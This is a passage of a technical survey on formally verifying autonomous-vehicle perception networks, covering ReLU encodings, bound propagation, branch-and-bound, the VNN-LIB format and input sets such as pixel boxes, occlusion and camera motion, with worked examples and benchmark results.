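# Formal verification of neural networks for autonomous-vehicle perception: encoding input constraints and output risk properties

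## What a verification query asks and how a solver answers it

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network never produces a forbidden output for any input in a stated set. In testing, engineers run the network on a finite sample of inputs and count the mistakes, so a thousand kilometres of test driving shows only how the network handled the images from that drive. If engineers can specify the input set, a proof covers every input in it, including images that no camera has ever recorded.

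Autonomous vehicles are an obvious candidate for such proofs because their perception software, which turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, relies heavily on neural networks. These networks take in camera images and output the positions of pedestrians, cars and lane markings, or in some designs a steering command. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had self-driving cars in mind when they built an early solver-based tool for checking image classifiers. The central difficulty they met is that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the standard of correctness is what a person would see. Nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as inequalities on pixel values, the way an engineer can write a speed limit as an inequality. Most ways around this difficulty still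 produce the same kind of query for a solver.

### The query and its negated form

A feed-forward network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs another list of numbers. For a camera image, the input list holds one brightness value per pixel and colour channel. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and constants. In much of the verification literature, the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its sum z is zero or more, and inactive when z is negative.

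A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose the inputs are two pixels, the output is a steering correction, and a correction of 0.5 or more would take the car out of its lane.

A verification query adds two conditions to the network. The input constraint, φ, specifies the inputs the proof covers. The risk property, ψ, describes the outputs that must never occur, here y ≥ 0.5. The query is whether some input x satisfies φ while the network's output N(x) satisfies ψ. Such an input is a counterexample. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, treat the query as a reachability problem, by analogy with checking whether a program that starts in one set of states can end up in another.

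An engineer wants to prove the negation of this statement, that no input satisfying φ produces an output satisfying ψ. Solvers work on the existence question because they are built to find values that satisfy constraints. If a solver finds such values, anyone can run the network on them and confirm the bad output. If it shows that none exist, it reports "unsatisfiable", which is the result the engineer wants because it proves the property.

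Negating a requirement can also turn an "and" into an "or". Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give the example of a small network that imitates an adaptive cruise control. The network computes an acceleration from the car's speed, the relative speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance to it. The acceleration should stay between −3 and 1, so a counterexample is an input for which it falls below −3 *or* rises above 1, and a solver may treat these as separate queries. The input constraint is easy to write here because it is a range for each of three physical quantities, but it is harder to write for a camera image.

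If φ requires only that both inputs of the two-pixel network lie between 0 and 1, the search quickly finds the counterexample (1, 0), which gives y = 1 − 0 = 1. Adding the condition x₂ ≥ 0.3 removes that input. The largest possible y is then 0.4, at x₂ = 0.3 with x₁ anywhere from 0.7 to 1, so no counterexample remains. A person can work this out with a little algebra, but a solver needs a method that also works for a hundred thousand neurons.

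### The pixel box

For images, the commonest φ is a box around one recorded picture. Take an image whose pixel values xᵢ lie between 0 and 1, choose a small number ε, and let every pixel move independently by at most ε:

xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1, for every i

With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.60 may take any value from 0.50 to 0.70, and a pixel at 0.95 may take any value from 0.85 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the box is defined by about 300,000 inequalities, two for each value. Each inequality is linear and involves only one input value, which makes it the easiest kind of constraint for a solver to handle. The input set of the two-pixel network, with x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0.3 to 1, is also a box, but its sides are unequal.

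For a classifier, the matching ψ is the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the classifier is locally robust at that image, meaning that no change within the box alters the label. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the user picks the region and that the method assumes a person would give every image in it the same label.

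### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can report "safe", return a counterexample, or stop at "unknown". It is sound if it never reports "safe" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer and never stops at "unknown". Soundness is indispensable, whereas a verifier without completeness can still be very useful. (A program that answers "unknown" to everything is perfectly sound.)

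*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains that complete verifiers reason about the exact set of outputs the network can reach from the inputs in φ, while incomplete verifiers reason about a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, the network cannot reach one from φ, and the property is proved. If the larger set does contain a forbidden output, the result is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to reach that output. A complete verifier with a time limit will also leave some queries unresolved, but its users can settle more of them by allowing more time.

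### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

An exact method needs the network in a form that a solver accepts. One such form is the mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are linear already, and the kink in the ReLU is the only obstacle. Tjeng and colleagues remove it with one extra variable δ per neuron, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Suppose the sum z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then a = ReLU(z) holds exactly when some δ satisfies

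a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}

The integer variable δ selects which of the function's two straight pieces applies. Setting δ = 1 turns the fourth condition into a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then rules out negative z. Setting δ = 0 turns the third condition into a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 gives a = 0, and a ≥ z then rules out positive z.

In the two-pixel network with x₂ ≥ 0.3, the sum x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 0.7 and the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 from −0.7 to 1. The neurons become

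a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, a₁ ≤ 0.7δ₁, a₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + (1 − δ₁)

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1, a₂ ≤ δ₂, a₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 0.7(1 − δ₂)

The input ranges and the risk property a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.5 complete the program. With two neurons there are only four settings of the δ variables, and for each of them y is an ordinary linear function on part of the box:

| δ₁ | δ₂ | y on this part of the box | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
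| 1 | 1 | 1 − 2x₂ | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No row reaches 0.5, so the program has no solution and the property holds.

Many neurons need no δ. If φ also demanded x₁ ≤ 0.3, the sum x₁ − x₂ could never be positive, a₁ would always be 0, and y could not exceed 0. Such a neuron is called stable because its sign is the same for every input in the set. Stable neurons are the main reason that exact methods work on networks of any substantial size. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, they settled every test image, finding a counterexample for 4.38% of them and a proof for the rest. When they calculated the limits l and u for all possible images instead of for the small box, the average time per image on similar tasks rose from 3.5 seconds to 58, and the number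 of cases the solver explored per image rose from about two to about 650. These images are tiny grey digits, but the same effect applies to camera images. A larger input set lets more neurons change sign, and each of those adds a choice for the solver.

Some encodings replace l and u with a single constant M, the larger of −l and u. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) calls this fundamentally the same encoding with slightly worse bounds, and *SART* (2026), a proposal for reducing the number of integer variables, still starts from it. The choice matters when a solver relaxes the program, letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1 to get a quick upper limit on y. In the two-pixel network, that limit is 0.576 with separate l and u, and 0.7 with M = 1. Both limits are correct but too high to prove anything, though the tighter one leaves the solver less work.

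### Bound propagation

The limits l and u have to come from somewhere. Bound propagation supplies them by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron, layer by layer, from the limits on the input. In its simplest version, interval arithmetic, it needs nothing beyond addition and comparison. For the two-pixel network with x₂ ≥ 0.3:

1. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
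2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 0 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and at most 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
3. After the ReLUs, a₁ lies between 0 and 0.7, and a₂ between 0 and 1.
4. So y = a₁ − a₂ lies between −1 and 0.7.

The bound y ≤ 0.7 is true but useless here, since 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.5. y can reach 0.7 only if a₁ = 0.7, which requires x₁ = 1, and a₂ = 0, which requires x₁ ≤ 0.7. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared dependence on x₁.

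Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out how it works in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), and above every line αz with α between 0 and 1. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines. For an upper limit on y it takes the upper line wherever a neuron enters with a plus sign and the lower line wherever it enters with a minus sign. In the example, a₁ has a plus sign and a₂ a minus sign, so

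y ≤ (7/17)(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − α(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The bound depends on α, which we can choose freely. With α = 0, the largest value of the right-hand side is 0.7, no better than the interval bound. With α = 7/17, the two terms in x₁ cancel and the bound becomes y ≤ (14/17)(1 − x₂), which is at most 0.576 because x₂ is at least 0.3. No other α gives a lower maximum. The true maximum of y is 0.4, so the best linear bound is still 0.176 too high and does not settle the query. The technique is attractive because it needs only one backward pass through the network, which takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

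### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. The usual place to cut is the sign of a neuron whose sum can go either way. In the two-pixel network, take x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, then a₁ = 0, so y = −a₂, which is never above 0.
- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, then a₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, with no upper line needed. Taking α = 1 for the other neuron gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at most 0.4.

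Both limits are below 0.5 and every input falls under one of the two cases, so the proof is complete after a single split. Interval arithmetic would not have proved this even with the signs of both neurons fixed, because it does not account for x₁ cancelling and still gives 0.7 for the part where both neurons are active.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, each defined by the neuron signs fixed so far. It removes one from the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property, that branch is finished. If not, the verifier picks another undecided neuron and adds two subproblems to the list, one for each sign. When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. The method is complete because splitting ends once every neuron has a fixed sign,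 and the remaining problem is a linear program that a solver can answer exactly.

The bounds usually improve as splits accumulate, but they can get worse because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for each subproblem. On small image benchmarks, Ren and colleagues found that the bound never got worse along 72 to 99 per cent of the branches, depending on the network. They used this regularity to skip intermediate subproblems, which cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent.

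The alternative is to split the input ranges. In the two-pixel network, repeatedly halving the range of x₁ gives six boxes: x₁ from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.75, and four slices of width 0.0625 above that. The interval bound for y is below 0.5 on each box, so even plain intervals are enough to finish the proof. Splitting suits control problems with a handful of inputs, which are the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues. It is much less promising for a camera image, which has 150,000 ranges to halve, none of which matters much on its own.

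The tutorial recommends that the verifier first search briefly for a counterexample by following gradients, since one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. If it finds none, it then tries a single round of bound propagation without branching, and branches only if that fails to prove the property. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown".

The input set in this procedure has to be a box, which limits how road scenes can be described. Li and colleagues get around this by moving any other input condition to the output side. To prove y < 0.5 for the inputs in the box with x₁ ≥ x₂, one proves that for every input in the box, either x₁ < x₂ or y < 0.5.

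### How hard the problem is

With k neurons of undecided sign, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, or about 10³⁰ for k = 100. Branch-and-bound is designed to rule out most of them in large groups. How well this works varies from query to query, partly because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with this property can be translated efficiently into a verification query. An algorithm that answered all queries in polynomial time would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

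Guy Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in the proof. The original argument was that one can guess a counterexample and check it by running the network, but the guessed numbers might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive neurons as the evidence. Once that pattern is given, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

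NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a query with mostly stable neurons can be solved quickly, as the digit classifier queries were. Sälzer and Lange also point out that if the number of ReLU neurons stays below some fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time however many inputs there are. Undecided neurons, more than pixels, make a query take longer to solve.

### Writing the query down: VNN-LIB

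Different verifiers can only answer the same query if they read the same file. The standard format is VNN-LIB. The network sits in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the VNN-LIB file holds φ and ψ as a list of assertions in a bracketed notation with the operator first. After an opening line that gives the version number, the two-pixel query in version 2.0 looks like this:

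```
(declare-network steering
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.5))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x₁ and X[1] is x₂. The first four assertions are φ and the last is ψ. The solver searches for an input that makes all five true, and for this file the correct answer is "unsatisfiable". If the 0.3 were changed to 0.0, (1, 0) would be a correct answer.

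A version 1.0 file would have had much the same assertions but no declarations. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four problems with version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible dialects. It assumed one network with one input and one output. It had no types, so a file could not specify whether the arithmetic used real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. And it had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem.

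That last gap could reverse the meaning of an answer. Demarchi and colleagues, describing version 1.0, had the output condition define the *safe* zone. In the annual competition for verifiers, the assertions instead describe a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A user who wrote y ≤ 0.5 as the goal would get "satisfiable" from a competition tool, along with a harmless input as the alleged counterexample. Version 2.0 specifies that a query is satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

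*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and it came into use during 2026. It has a formal grammar and a type system. One of the types, the `real` in the example, explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. A file can now declare several networks, or the same network twice, so a query can ask whether a compressed copy of a lane-keeping network steers differently from the original on some image. A file can also constrain the values at a hidden layer, which matters for methods that describe a scene by what the network computes internally rather than by its pixels.

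The remaining addition is nonlinear operations, though accounts differ slightly on whether they are new. Ladner and colleagues write that version 2.0 handles them and its predecessor did not. Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operations are unchanged, yet they list nonlinear arithmetic among the new advanced features. Either way, the version 2.0 grammar clearly allows one variable to be multiplied by another, as in the area of a detector's bounding box, and a solver can declare which features it supports through a standard interface. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file. The tools could read most of these files, and fell back to the 1.0 text when they met constructs they did not support.

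## Describing inputs as small changes to recorded images

The pixel box is one example of a broader approach. Engineers start from a recorded image with a known label, choose a kind and size of change that should make no difference, and use a solver to try to prove that no changed image produces a forbidden output. The images that such changes can produce form the perturbation set. Huang and colleagues had in mind changes caused by scratches, awkward camera angles and bad weather.

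Supporters point out that the constraint is exact. It consists of a formula and a number, so anyone can check whether an image satisfies it. It contains nothing learned from data, so the proof doesn't depend on the accuracy of a second network, and it can be encoded for a solver with little translation. It also sets a minimum standard that is hard to dispute, since a sign classifier that confuses two speed limits when the picture gets slightly brighter is plainly unfit for a car. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects formal verification to count as evidence of compliance, although the agency considers current techniques limited in scale and in what they can express.

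For a classifier, "no difference" means the same label. A direct perception network maps a camera image straight to driving quantities, such as the distance to the car in front, and these numbers will always shift a little. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) therefore adds a tolerance Δ, so that an output is wrong only if it differs from the label by more than Δ. The tolerance can hardly be zero, because the labels are imprecise. When Cheng marked the centre of the lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks commonly differed by 10 pixels.

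### The pixel box on realistic images

The pixel box suits sensor noise, which affects each pixel separately. It is also the most demanding choice for a given size of change, as a study with the aircraft maker Boeing illustrates. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, applied a complete verifier to a classifier with about 100,000 neurons, using 20 colour images of people, vehicles and aeroplanes, each 255 by 255 pixels. With ε = 0.0001, the verifier proved all 20 images robust, taking about 2,500 seconds each. With ε = 0.001, it proved six robust, found counterexamples for two and reached the two-hour limit on the other twelve. With ε = 0.01, it proved none robust and found ten counterexamples.

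If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004. The two smaller boxes therefore contain no 8-bit image other than the original. The proofs for those boxes are valid, but they cover only changes that such a camera could not record.

The verification competition has a driving example with larger boxes. Its traffic-sign benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, uses three binarized networks, whose weights or activations take only the values −1 and +1 so that they run efficiently on small hardware. The networks sort German road signs into 43 classes from images 64, 48 and 30 pixels square, with accuracies of 96, 95 and 82 per cent respectively. The designers picked three test images at random for each network and set ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, evidently on the raw scale from 0 to 255. The nine images give 45 queries,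 each with a limit of 480 seconds, which adds up to the six hours that the rules allow. The benchmark is for comparing verifiers. Even a perfect score would show only that the networks withstand noise of up to about 6 per cent of the brightness range on nine images, which are far too few to assess a sign classifier.

The box also contains many images that no camera would produce. With ε = 0.2, which is needed to include a copy of the image that is brighter by 0.2 everywhere, the box also includes every speckled version in which some pixels brighten by 0.2 while their neighbours darken by 0.2. A solver has to rule out a mistake on all of these images.

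### Brightness and contrast

A change in lighting moves all the pixels together, so a single number can describe it. Elboher and colleagues write a brightness change as

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b, with −β ≤ b ≤ β

and a contrast change as

x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ), with 1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ

where μ is a fixed average brightness. For one image, each of these sets is a line segment in the space of all images. The encoding is exact and needs only an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness, the new layer has one additional input b, connected to every pixel with weight 1. For contrast, c is the only input, and the recorded pixel values become the weights.

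Brightness is easy to combine with noise because xᵢ and b can both vary in a sum. Contrast is harder to combine with noise because c multiplies xᵢ, and most verifiers cannot handle the product of two unknowns. The formulas also allow pixel values above 1 or below 0. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) clips these to the valid range. Clipping a number z takes two more ReLUs per pixel, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range, and 1 above it.

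Elboher and colleagues tested a prototype Airbus classifier that labels objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. It takes grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, has about 8,000 ReLUs, and chooses between aircraft, vehicle, person and nothing. They used the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that it classified correctly as starting points. For each image they set up a grid of 30 queries, with noise up to 0.2 and brightness changes up to 0.5. A proof for a large bound also holds for smaller ones, and a counterexample within a small bound also lies within larger ones, so they could fill in 59 per cent of the answers without running the verifier. The verifier still ran 13,231 times, and 48 images exceeded the 80-hour limit per image. None of the contrast queries timed out, probably because c was the only free input.

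The classifier was much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can partly filter out sensor noise but cannot predict outdoor light. However, every brightness change of up to 0.1 lies inside the pixel box with ε = 0.1. Any network must therefore be at least as robust to those brightness changes as to noise within the box, and only the size of the gap between them is a finding about this network.

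### Occlusion and a few altered pixels

Dirt, stickers and leaves completely change a small part of the picture and leave the rest unchanged. A pixel box describes this badly, because a black patch on a white sign needs ε = 1, and the box then contains every possible image. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the position of the patch as the unknown. In one of its examples, a network reads a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h after changes within a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. In another, a single-coloured patch of 3 by 3 pixels makes the network misread a different 70 km/h sign the same way.

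Their encoding uses ReLUs to draw the patch. Suppose it is w pixels wide and starts at column a. For column j, the added layers compute

r = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − j) − ReLU(j + 1 − a − w))

With a = 4 and w = 3, r is 1 for columns 4, 5 and 6 and 0 for the others. With a = 4.5, columns 4 and 7 each get 0.5 because the patch covers half of each. A matching formula gives a value q for each row, and ReLU(r + q − 1) is the share of the pixel that the patch hides. For a black patch, the new pixel value is the old value times the visible share. The verifier then receives one longer network whose inputs describe the patch, so allowing any position means giving a range for two numbers. The problem is still NP-complete. Guo and colleagues speed up verification by dividing the positions into smaller regions and testing the most likely wrong labels first.

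The altered pixels may also be scattered, for example where a sensor has dead cells. The set is then "any t pixels may take any value", and the difficulty is the number of ways to choose them. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 178 million sets of three. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, build on an older idea from combinatorics, the covering design. This is a collection of larger blocks of pixels chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. With seven pixels and t = 2 there are 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three are enough:

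123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

For each block, the verifier lets the pixels inside it range from 0 to 1 and fixes the rest, which gives an ordinary box. If every block passes, no change to two pixels can alter the label. Because each query covers changes to three pixels and the property concerns only two, a block may fail even though the property holds. The verifier must then divide that block further.

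Finding a good covering takes a lot of time and memory. Shapira and colleagues reduce both by predicting the block sizes of candidate coverings before building any, then generating the chosen one as the analysis proceeds. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch-and-bound to the same problem. It describes a later refinement in which the verifier computes its bound for at most t changed pixels within a block instead of letting the whole block vary.

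### Rotation, translation and the curved set of images

Geometric changes move brightness from one pixel to another. To compute a pixel of a rotated image, one traces its position back to the recorded image. That position usually falls between four pixels, so bilinear interpolation computes the new value as an average of those four, weighted by closeness.

The resulting set of images is hard to enclose tightly. Take a row of pixels with a white lane marking (value 1) at position 1 and black road (value 0) everywhere else, and shift it right by κ pixels, with κ between 0 and 2. As κ increases, the values of pixels 1 and 2 change gradually from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0). A box around this path has to include (1, 1), a marking twice as wide as the real one. Any convex enclosure, such as one described by linear inequalities, has to include (0.5, 0), a faint marking that no shift produces.

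In two dimensions the path also bends smoothly. If a single white pixel on a black background moves diagonally by κ pixels in each direction, with κ between 0 and 1, the value left at its old position is (1 − κ)². Rotation adds sines and cosines. Solvers for linear constraints cannot handle such curves directly, so the usual approach is to bound each pixel's value between two linear functions of κ. Because all the bounds share the same κ, they keep some of the dependence between pixels, whereas a box treats each pixel as independent.

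A line drawn through a few sampled points may cross the curve between them, and the proof would then miss some images. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how to correct this, following a 2019 method called DeepG. For the diagonal shift it works as follows:

1. Sample the curve at κ = 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0. Fit a lower line that stays at or below these points with the smallest average gap. Their rule selects 0.5 − 0.5κ.
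2. Find a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. This is a Lipschitz constant, and here it is 1.5.
3. Divide the range of κ into equal pieces and compute, at the middle of each, how far the line lies above the curve. Add 1.5 times half the width of a piece to the largest result, and lower the line by the total.

The line needs lowering because its value at κ = 0.75 is 0.125, while the curve's is only 0.0625. With one piece, the correction in step 3 is 0.75, which makes the bound useless. With ten pieces the correction is 0.1375, and with a hundred it is 0.070, close to the necessary 0.0625. The corrected line is a valid bound in all three cases, and extra computation only makes it tighter.

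Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use several lines on each side of the curve instead of one. In the same example, any single lower line leaves a gap of at least 0.25 somewhere, while two lower lines that meet at κ = 0.5 can stay within 0.0625 of the curve throughout.

Yang and colleagues applied geometric verification to a network that predicts a steering angle from road images in the Udacity dataset. They allowed the image to rotate by up to 2° either way and computed the range of angles that the network might output. With ordinary training, that range was 180° wide, from full left to full right, because interval arithmetic, their method of bounding, could not exclude any angle. This does not mean that the network swerves when the camera tilts. After they included the verifier's bounds in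 the training objective, the average width fell to 5.43°. The average error on unrotated images was 5.36°, slightly better than the 6.07° from ordinary training. Whether a width of 5.43° is good enough depends on the tolerance Δ, which someone still has to choose.

### Camera motion

Rotating a flat picture is a poor model of a camera that turns or moves forward, because perspective stretches some parts more than others. If the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a road marking, a homography maps one view of it exactly to any other. A homography is a 3-by-3 matrix followed by a division that accounts for depth. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives this matrix for all six camera motions, three rotations and three translations, and extends the method of Batten and colleagues to homographies.

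For a yaw, where the camera turns left or right by an angle ψ, the formula for a pixel on the horizontal centre line is simple. If the pixel lies d pixels from the centre and f is the focal length in pixels, its brightness comes from the position

f·tan(ψ + arctan(d/f))

in the recorded image. Take f = 100 and d = 50. At ψ = 0 the pixel shows what was at position 50, at 5° what was at 61.4, and at 10° what was at 74.2. The second 5° moves it further than the first. Over the full 10° the pixel sweeps across 24 pixels of the recorded image and may pass several edges on the way, so its brightness can rise and fall repeatedly. Two straight lines cannot enclose such a curve tightly.

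The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope in the range. Durand and colleagues show that for yaw, horizontal movement can be steepest at only three angles, so a program can check each one. In the example, the steepest slope is about 2.7 pixels per degree, so next to a sharp edge the pixel could go from black to white in under 0.4°. The formula is undefined where its denominator reaches zero, but in their experiments this happened only beyond 72°.

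They tighten the enclosure mainly by using two lines above and two below for every pixel, and by halving the range of κ from the start, discarding any piece that cannot contain a larger error than one already found. They compared their method with Batten and colleagues' on plain rotations, because the latter handles only flat transformations. For rotations of 5° on small colour photographs, the time per image fell by 89 per cent, from 910 seconds to 99, but the enclosed area shrank by only 1 per cent. At 20°, the time fell by 40 per cent and the area by 7 per cent.

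They then took networks from the verification competition and tried to prove that the labels of 100 images per dataset would survive various camera motions:

| Camera motion | Handwritten digits, % proved | Small photographs, % proved | German traffic signs, % proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
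| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The last column matters most for vehicles, and it is zero throughout, with 178 queries timing out. Durand and colleagues take this as further evidence that the sign networks are brittle, which is plausible, as these networks also do badly against plain pixel noise. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than it looks. The verifier gives exact answers about the enclosure, which includes images that no camera motion produces, and some of the counterexamples may be among those. A turning camera also brings in things at the border that the recorded image does not contain, so the method has to fill the gap with invented pixels. Using mirrored image content instead of black left the sign networks' results unchanged, which suggests that black filling did not put them at an unfair disadvantage.

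Robustness quickly becomes impossible to prove as the motions get larger. For the digits, the share of images proved robust to yaw falls from 76 per cent at 1° to 25 per cent at 5° and to zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible. Its developers had trained it without considering robustness. Durand and colleagues could prove it robust on 16 per cent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and on 1 per cent for rotations of 1°.

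The formula for translation assumes a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. That fits a road sign seen on its own but not a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. (Pure rotation about the centre of the camera is an exception, since it does not change which objects hide which, and the formula then holds for any scene.)

### From one frame to the next

MetaRoom, another benchmark in the verification competition, handles depth with a dense three-dimensional scan. It is an indoor robotics dataset whose networks sort 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 object classes. The designers projected the scan onto the image plane for camera positions within a tiny range and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The query is therefore a pixel box again, with a different width for every pixel. According to Ladner and colleagues, the ranges are about 0.00001 m for movement along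 one axis and 0.00025° for rotation around another.

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera recording 30 frames a second moves 0.46 m between frames, about 46,000 times the MetaRoom translation radius. Proofs with this radius would cover only isolated points along a recorded drive, even on an empty road. Verifiers can handle larger radii, but this one was chosen for a competition in which each query has to finish within minutes. The runway experiment used 10 cm shifts, which are ten thousand times larger and about a fifth of the distance between frames, but few of its proofs succeeded.

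The standard response is to split the range of motion into pieces and verify each one, as verifiers do with input ranges. This often works well. For rotations of up to 30° in either direction on handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues verified 86 per cent of images with pieces of 6° and 98 per cent with pieces of 1°. The second figure equals the network's ordinary accuracy, so smaller pieces could not raise it.

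Each piece takes time to check, though, and larger images need finer pieces. With rotations of up to 10° split into 1° pieces, DeepG proved 65 per cent of a set of small photographs, taking 2,390 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues' version for graphics processors did the same in 7.6 seconds. On slightly larger photographs, their version proved 18 per cent, even with rotations of no more than 5° and pieces a few hundredths of a degree wide. Finer pieces do not always make up for a crude enclosure. On the first set of photographs, the fast interval method of Yang and colleagues stopped improving at 23 per cent, and making the pieces another ten times smaller only raised the time from 44 seconds to 443.

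The number of pieces also multiplies with each kind of motion. MetaRoom's translation range is 0.00002 m from end to end, so covering the 0.46 m between two frames would take about 23,000 queries for forward motion alone. Adding 1° of rotation, in pieces of 0.0005°, would raise the total to 46 million. At one second per query, that is about a year and a half of computing for a thirtieth of a second of driving. Better enclosures allow much larger pieces, but a camera on a car moves in six ways at once, and even ten pieces for each would require a million queries per recorded image.

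## Describing inputs by a scene condition learned from labelled images

A perturbation set contains only images close to one recorded image, but safety requirements for driving concern whole kinds of scene. An engineer may want to prove that a network never steers far to the left on any road that bends strongly to the right, whatever the weather, the road surface or the traffic ahead. No formula on pixels captures "bends strongly to the right", but almost anyone can tell from a photograph whether a road does. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019; published at DATE 2020) proposes learning the condition from such judgements, and uses a driving network from Audi as its test case.

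### A classifier in place of a formula

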